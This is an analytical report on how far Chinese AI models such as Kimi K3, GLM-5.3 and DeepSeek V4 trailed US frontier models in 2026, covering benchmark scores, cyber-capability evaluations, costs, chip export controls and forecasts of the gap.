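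Kimi K3's results in cybersecurity were much weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American government institutes. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code. The best US models managed it on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes tested the US models with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them.

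These tests cover only one field, and the institutes called them preliminary. The results do not contradict Artificial Analysis's, because a model can be close to the frontier in office work and far from it in hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi weighed both kinds of evidence and estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, with a best guess of six. The estimate was cautious partly because K3's published results all came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

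### US releases since July

American developers soon moved ahead again. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3, and by early September it had also released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

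On 4 September Moonshot ranked fifth among developers on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Z.ai was sixth, ahead of Google. Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index that day, dropping GPQA Diamond as too easy and doubling the weight of private test material to 40 per cent. Moonshot's fall in the ranking therefore reflects both new American models and harder tests.

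Scores from different months can't safely be compared because Artificial Analysis revises its index. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54, 6 points below GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In July, the same model scored 44 because the index had changed.

The US frontier then rose faster than usual. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and about 17 above K3. A 17-point gain would take more than 14 months at the usual pace, but by release dates, only eight months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro reached K3's level.

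Both figures are best read as upper limits, because Chinese developers have also released new models. Epoch AI's scores of 1 September include neither Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, nor DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. K3 had scored 1,668 a month earlier. Over the same period, the best US score mentioned in the two reports rose from 1,760 to 1,849, so the gap on this test narrowed only slightly, from 92 points to 80.

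The lag in December 2026 is uncertain, but it is probably longer than the four months of mid-July, since K3's release was an unusually good moment for China and several stronger US models have followed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that the lag could be up to nine months.

### Long tasks

Developers increasingly sell AI agents, which carry out many steps without help. Small differences in reliability matter more on such work. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a 32-step task without an error about 52 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will do so about 19 per cent of the time.

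The British and American institutes tested the models on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable US models. K3 was still a large advance on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month, which reached only step 11.

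K3 did much better at long office tasks. AA-Briefcase tests models on projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of files to read. In July, K3 came second to Fable 5. Because Artificial Analysis keeps the test material private, this result is the best evidence against the view that Chinese models do well only on tests their developers have seen. In September, American models took the top four places.

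### Comparing models at the same cost

Most rankings don't limit how much computation each model uses. A customer with a fixed budget may care more about what a task costs. The table gives Artificial Analysis's average cost per task from July.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | roughly level with Kimi K3 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above Kimi K3 | $1.04 |
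| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 cost about half as much as an American model of similar ability, but the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol cost only ten cents more per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a twentieth as much as K3. V4 Pro's eight-month lag may not matter for simple work it can do reliably.

Such cost advantages depend on which models are compared. CAISI looked for a US model about as good as V4 Pro and no more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, in 2025, it found that they trailed US models on both cost and performance. By September 2026, the models with the best Intelligence Index scores for their cost came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and one Chinese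 developer, Z.ai.

### Unreleased US models

All of these comparisons use release dates, but some companies release finished models sooner than others. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. It also says that both American companies very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai or Moonshot do.

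Suppose a US company releases a model three months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a matching model four months later, one week after finishing it. The Chinese model was then finished nearly seven months after the US one. The true delays are not public and differ from model to model, so no single correction works for the whole table.

CAISI's scores give one indication of how much public comparisons can leave out. Epoch AI's list does not include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on the browser-attack test, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. Counting it would more than double GLM-5.2's deficit to Anthropic on that test, from about 17 points to 36.

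Which gap matters depends on the purpose. A business choosing a model can only use released models. A government worried about cyberattacks, or about which country will first automate AI research, has more reason to care about the unreleased models inside the laboratories.

### From 3 per cent to two years

The smallest published figure for the gap is around 3 per cent, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October as the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

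A small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. K3 scored 5.2 points, or 3.2 per cent, below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but it came out more than four months after the first US model to reach K3's level.

Percentages are also misleading on scales with an arbitrary zero. Yicai Global describes GLM-5.3's 1,769 points on GDPval-AA as about 4 per cent below Claude Opus 5's 1,849. If the scale were shifted so that every score was 1,000 points lower, the same 80-point gap would be about 9 per cent. On the usual version of this scale, an 80-point gap means judges would prefer the stronger model's work about 61 per cent of the time.

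Claims of a gap of weeks mostly date from K3's release. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had a new model that was part of the story. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Artificial Analysis's ranking gives this some support in a comparison with Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, but not with Fable 5 or the Pro models.

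People in the Chinese industry disagree about the size of the gap. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed to two or three months. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put it at three to six months. That fits Epoch AI's figures for the best Chinese models of 2026 but is shorter than the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

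Some Chinese founders reportedly say that Chinese models trail the US frontier by about two years. No test of released models in 2026 shows a lag that long, and even the 15-month lag in June 2024 was much shorter. The founders may be describing something these tests do not measure, such as how long a Chinese company would need to match unreleased American models, or to reach the same level without American chips or training data from American models.

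## How much of the gap the chip limits explain

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their released models trail by months. Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares the two countries' investment and training compute in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, though Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Either compute matters less than these figures suggest, or Chinese developers have found ways to make up for much of the shortage.

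### From a compute deficit to a lag in months

A developer's "effective compute" is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If two developers use the same methods, the one with less compute reaches any given level later:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in the leader's effective compute)

The table applies this formula to two assumed growth rates.

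| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag at fivefold growth a year | Lag at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months |
| 33 times | 26 months | 18 months |

Most tests in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. At tenfold growth a year, that corresponds to only a twofold to fivefold deficit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gives part of the explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

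Kimi K3's pretraining probably took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of Anthropic's training runs were less than ten times as large as Moonshot's, and perhaps less than five times. A difference of that size could account for the whole measured lag. It is harder to explain how Chinese companies with so much less compute overall manage training runs this large.

### What followers can copy

Developers who follow the leaders can use methods and data that others have already developed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give an idea of how much compute this can save. They trained small models using combinations of the data collections and model recipes published each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer using both needs about 1/44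 of the compute required with 2019 data and recipes.

Their largest runs were about a millionth the size of K3's, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the factor may be quite different at the frontier. American companies can use public methods too, so a follower catches up only by avoiding work the leader had to do, such as failed experiments, or by learning from the leader's models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would be enough to shrink a tenfold deficit to between twofold and fivefold.

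Copying may be getting harder for Chinese developers. Anthropic's pretraining loss (lower is better) was 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025. It was 0.250 for a model from April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. If most of that improvement came from unpublished algorithms, Chinese developers cannot learn how to reproduce it from published research.

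### Chips from abroad

Chinese companies have also had more advanced chips than the export rules suggest. Tencent, for example, agreed to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan. At the average speed of DeepSeek's chips when training V3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 82 million chip-hours. If B200s are faster in proportion to their official performance scores, Tencent's cluster could finish such a run in about 100 days. A data centre at the new US threshold for rentals, with about 760 H100s, would take 12 years.

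K3 is weak evidence that good engineering can replace advanced chips, because Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek-V3 is not conclusive evidence either, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800s. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is a better test because the company used only Chinese chips, but the model is not usually counted among China's flagships.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

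Experiments greatly increase the compute a company needs. If final training runs took a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI, a Chinese company would need 10²⁷ operations in total to produce a model trained with 10²⁶. Tencent's cluster would take nearly three years to perform that many operations.

Kaplan likewise considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all require it. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms, but notes that improving them also requires compute for experiments. So a shortage of chips can hold a company back even if better algorithms matter more than larger training runs.

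Reinforcement learning can produce large gains without better pretraining. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

DeepSeek achieved a similar jump with R1, so a company with few chips could achieve the early gains from reinforcement learning. Further gains are likely to require more computing power as developers train agents on tasks that take hours.

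A company with too few chips to serve users loses revenue and customers. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers. Tests of released models do not measure this shortage.

### What Chinese executives call scarce

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Tencent's Dowson Tong have both blamed the limited supply of advanced chips for holding their companies back. In November 2026 Alibaba warned that the new US rules could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

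In an April 2025 People's Daily article, which Luong cites, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered" and called this a leading obstacle to better models.

Executives have reasons to favor some explanations over others. Blaming US controls can excuse weak results to investors, and an executive writing in the Communist Party's newspaper has reason to support the government's campaign to make more data available. Still, Liang and Tong describe limits on what their companies could buy, and both companies had plenty of money to spend.

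### The case that the controls work

Chinese companies have paid very high prices for smuggled servers, rented chips in several countries and risked sanctions to collect the outputs of US models. They would have little reason to do this if they could do as well with the chips legally available at home. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index, and with more chips, Chinese developers could presumably have done more experiments and larger training runs.

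The best counterargument is that the lag shrank from 15 months in June 2024 to four in July 2026, while the rules became stricter. Chip access alone is also not enough to reach the frontier. European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips without these restrictions, but none was among the top six developers on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026. Europe is an imperfect comparison, because China has more large technology companies that could fund frontier models.

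Supporters can answer that the controls had large gaps until recently, because Nvidia could still sell some useful chips to China and Chinese companies could legally rent better ones abroad. This is a fair defence, but it also means the record since 2022 cannot show how well strict controls work.

The Chinese government has also contributed to the shortage by keeping large numbers of H200s out of mainland China after the United States approved their sale. The effect of limited chips on Chinese AI is therefore larger than the effect of US controls alone.

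### The case that they backfire

Critics argue that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers and give Beijing more reason to support them. 凤凰网科技's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the gap in test scores narrowed from 15 per cent early in the year to 3 per cent partly because Chinese researchers are skilled at tuning models for domestic hardware. In Bloomberg's view, such progress also raises doubts about export limits.

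The 3 per cent figure is weak evidence for such a large claim because it matches the difference on a single test. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

Chinese companies' spending provides better evidence. Chan reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60 per cent in a year to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the quarter to September. The company also designs its own chips, and its chief executive calls the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

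But Huawei mainly lacks manufacturing equipment and memory, not customers. More orders can pay for research into replacements, but Huawei probably won't catch up with Nvidia before 2030. Beijing would probably favour domestic chips even if Washington lifted the controls, as its treatment of the H200 suggests. If the controls do backfire on chips, the harm to the United States will probably come in the 2030s.

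The controls may have had a faster effect on open models, because a company short of chips benefits when others host its models. But Chinese policy already favoured open source, and the study of GitHub forks that links the controls to open models has serious weaknesses.

### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong argues in *Two Loops*, a paper written for the US-China commission, that chip controls could slow frontier training without affecting an important Chinese advantage, which comes from two feedback loops. In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish models, outside developers improve them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt cheap open models, their machines produce data that is not on the internet, and companies use the data to train better models for the same work.

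Small models are enough for some uses of AI. In one Guangdong factory, AI that used data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. A small vision model running on local hardware can do this kind of work. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models.

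Other work for the commission supports the argument. Staheli (2026) told the commission in April, in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that open models and Chinese manufacturing reinforce each other. USCC's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) describes a government drive to commercialise data from sources such as sensors that never connect to the internet. Since 2023, Chinese accounting standards have let companies record some data as an asset.

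Luong is right that chip controls hardly affect small industrial models, which need little compute. The claim about data has less evidence. The Guangdong example shows that AI saved a factory money, but not that the factory's data produced a better model for anyone else. Images from one production line may not help much on another, and the owner may not want to share them. Luong acknowledges that strict data laws also limit sharing between Chinese companies.

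Small models also often start from larger ones or learn from them, so their quality still depends partly on the chips used to train the larger models. Factory data is unlikely to help much with programming, science or cybersecurity, which feature heavily in measurements of the frontier gap. If the second loop works as described, China could lead in factory automation and robotics while its best language models remain behind.

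### Forecasts since autumn 2026

The most repeated forecast, that the gap could grow to nine months, comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. As Parekh relays it, DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the gap was about three to six months and could reach nine if distillation became completely impossible.

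Ahmed presents the nine months as a result of several pressures, including export controls. But the researchers made their estimate before the November rule on renting chips, and the only reported condition for it is that distillation ends. Their reasoning is not public.

That condition may never be met. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. In August, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argued that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. The DeepSeek estimate is consistent with this, since it implies a loss of three to six months.

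Two other forecasts concern release dates. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes them from a German news report based on Reuters and The Information, which relied on unnamed insiders.

| Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November 2026, slips from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | New US restrictions disrupt its development |
| Moonshot takes 12 months or more between flagship models instead of six, so Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027 | Moonshot loses all access to computing abroad |

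If K4 launched as close to the frontier as K3 did, doubling the time between releases from six to 12 months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The national gap would grow by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in the meantime.

The size of the gap also depends on how fast the American companies move. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. At the higher figure, a US company would make 14.4 months' progress in a year, and a Chinese company without such tools would fall another 2.4 months behind. However, Chinese developers also use AI in their research, and the current effect at American companies is hard to establish. The research organisation METR examined the effect at Anthropic, but reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that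 the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

American companies may also choose to slow down. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its models' weights. If other leading US companies did the same, the pause could offset about half of the three months that a longer release cycle would add to Moonshot's lag.
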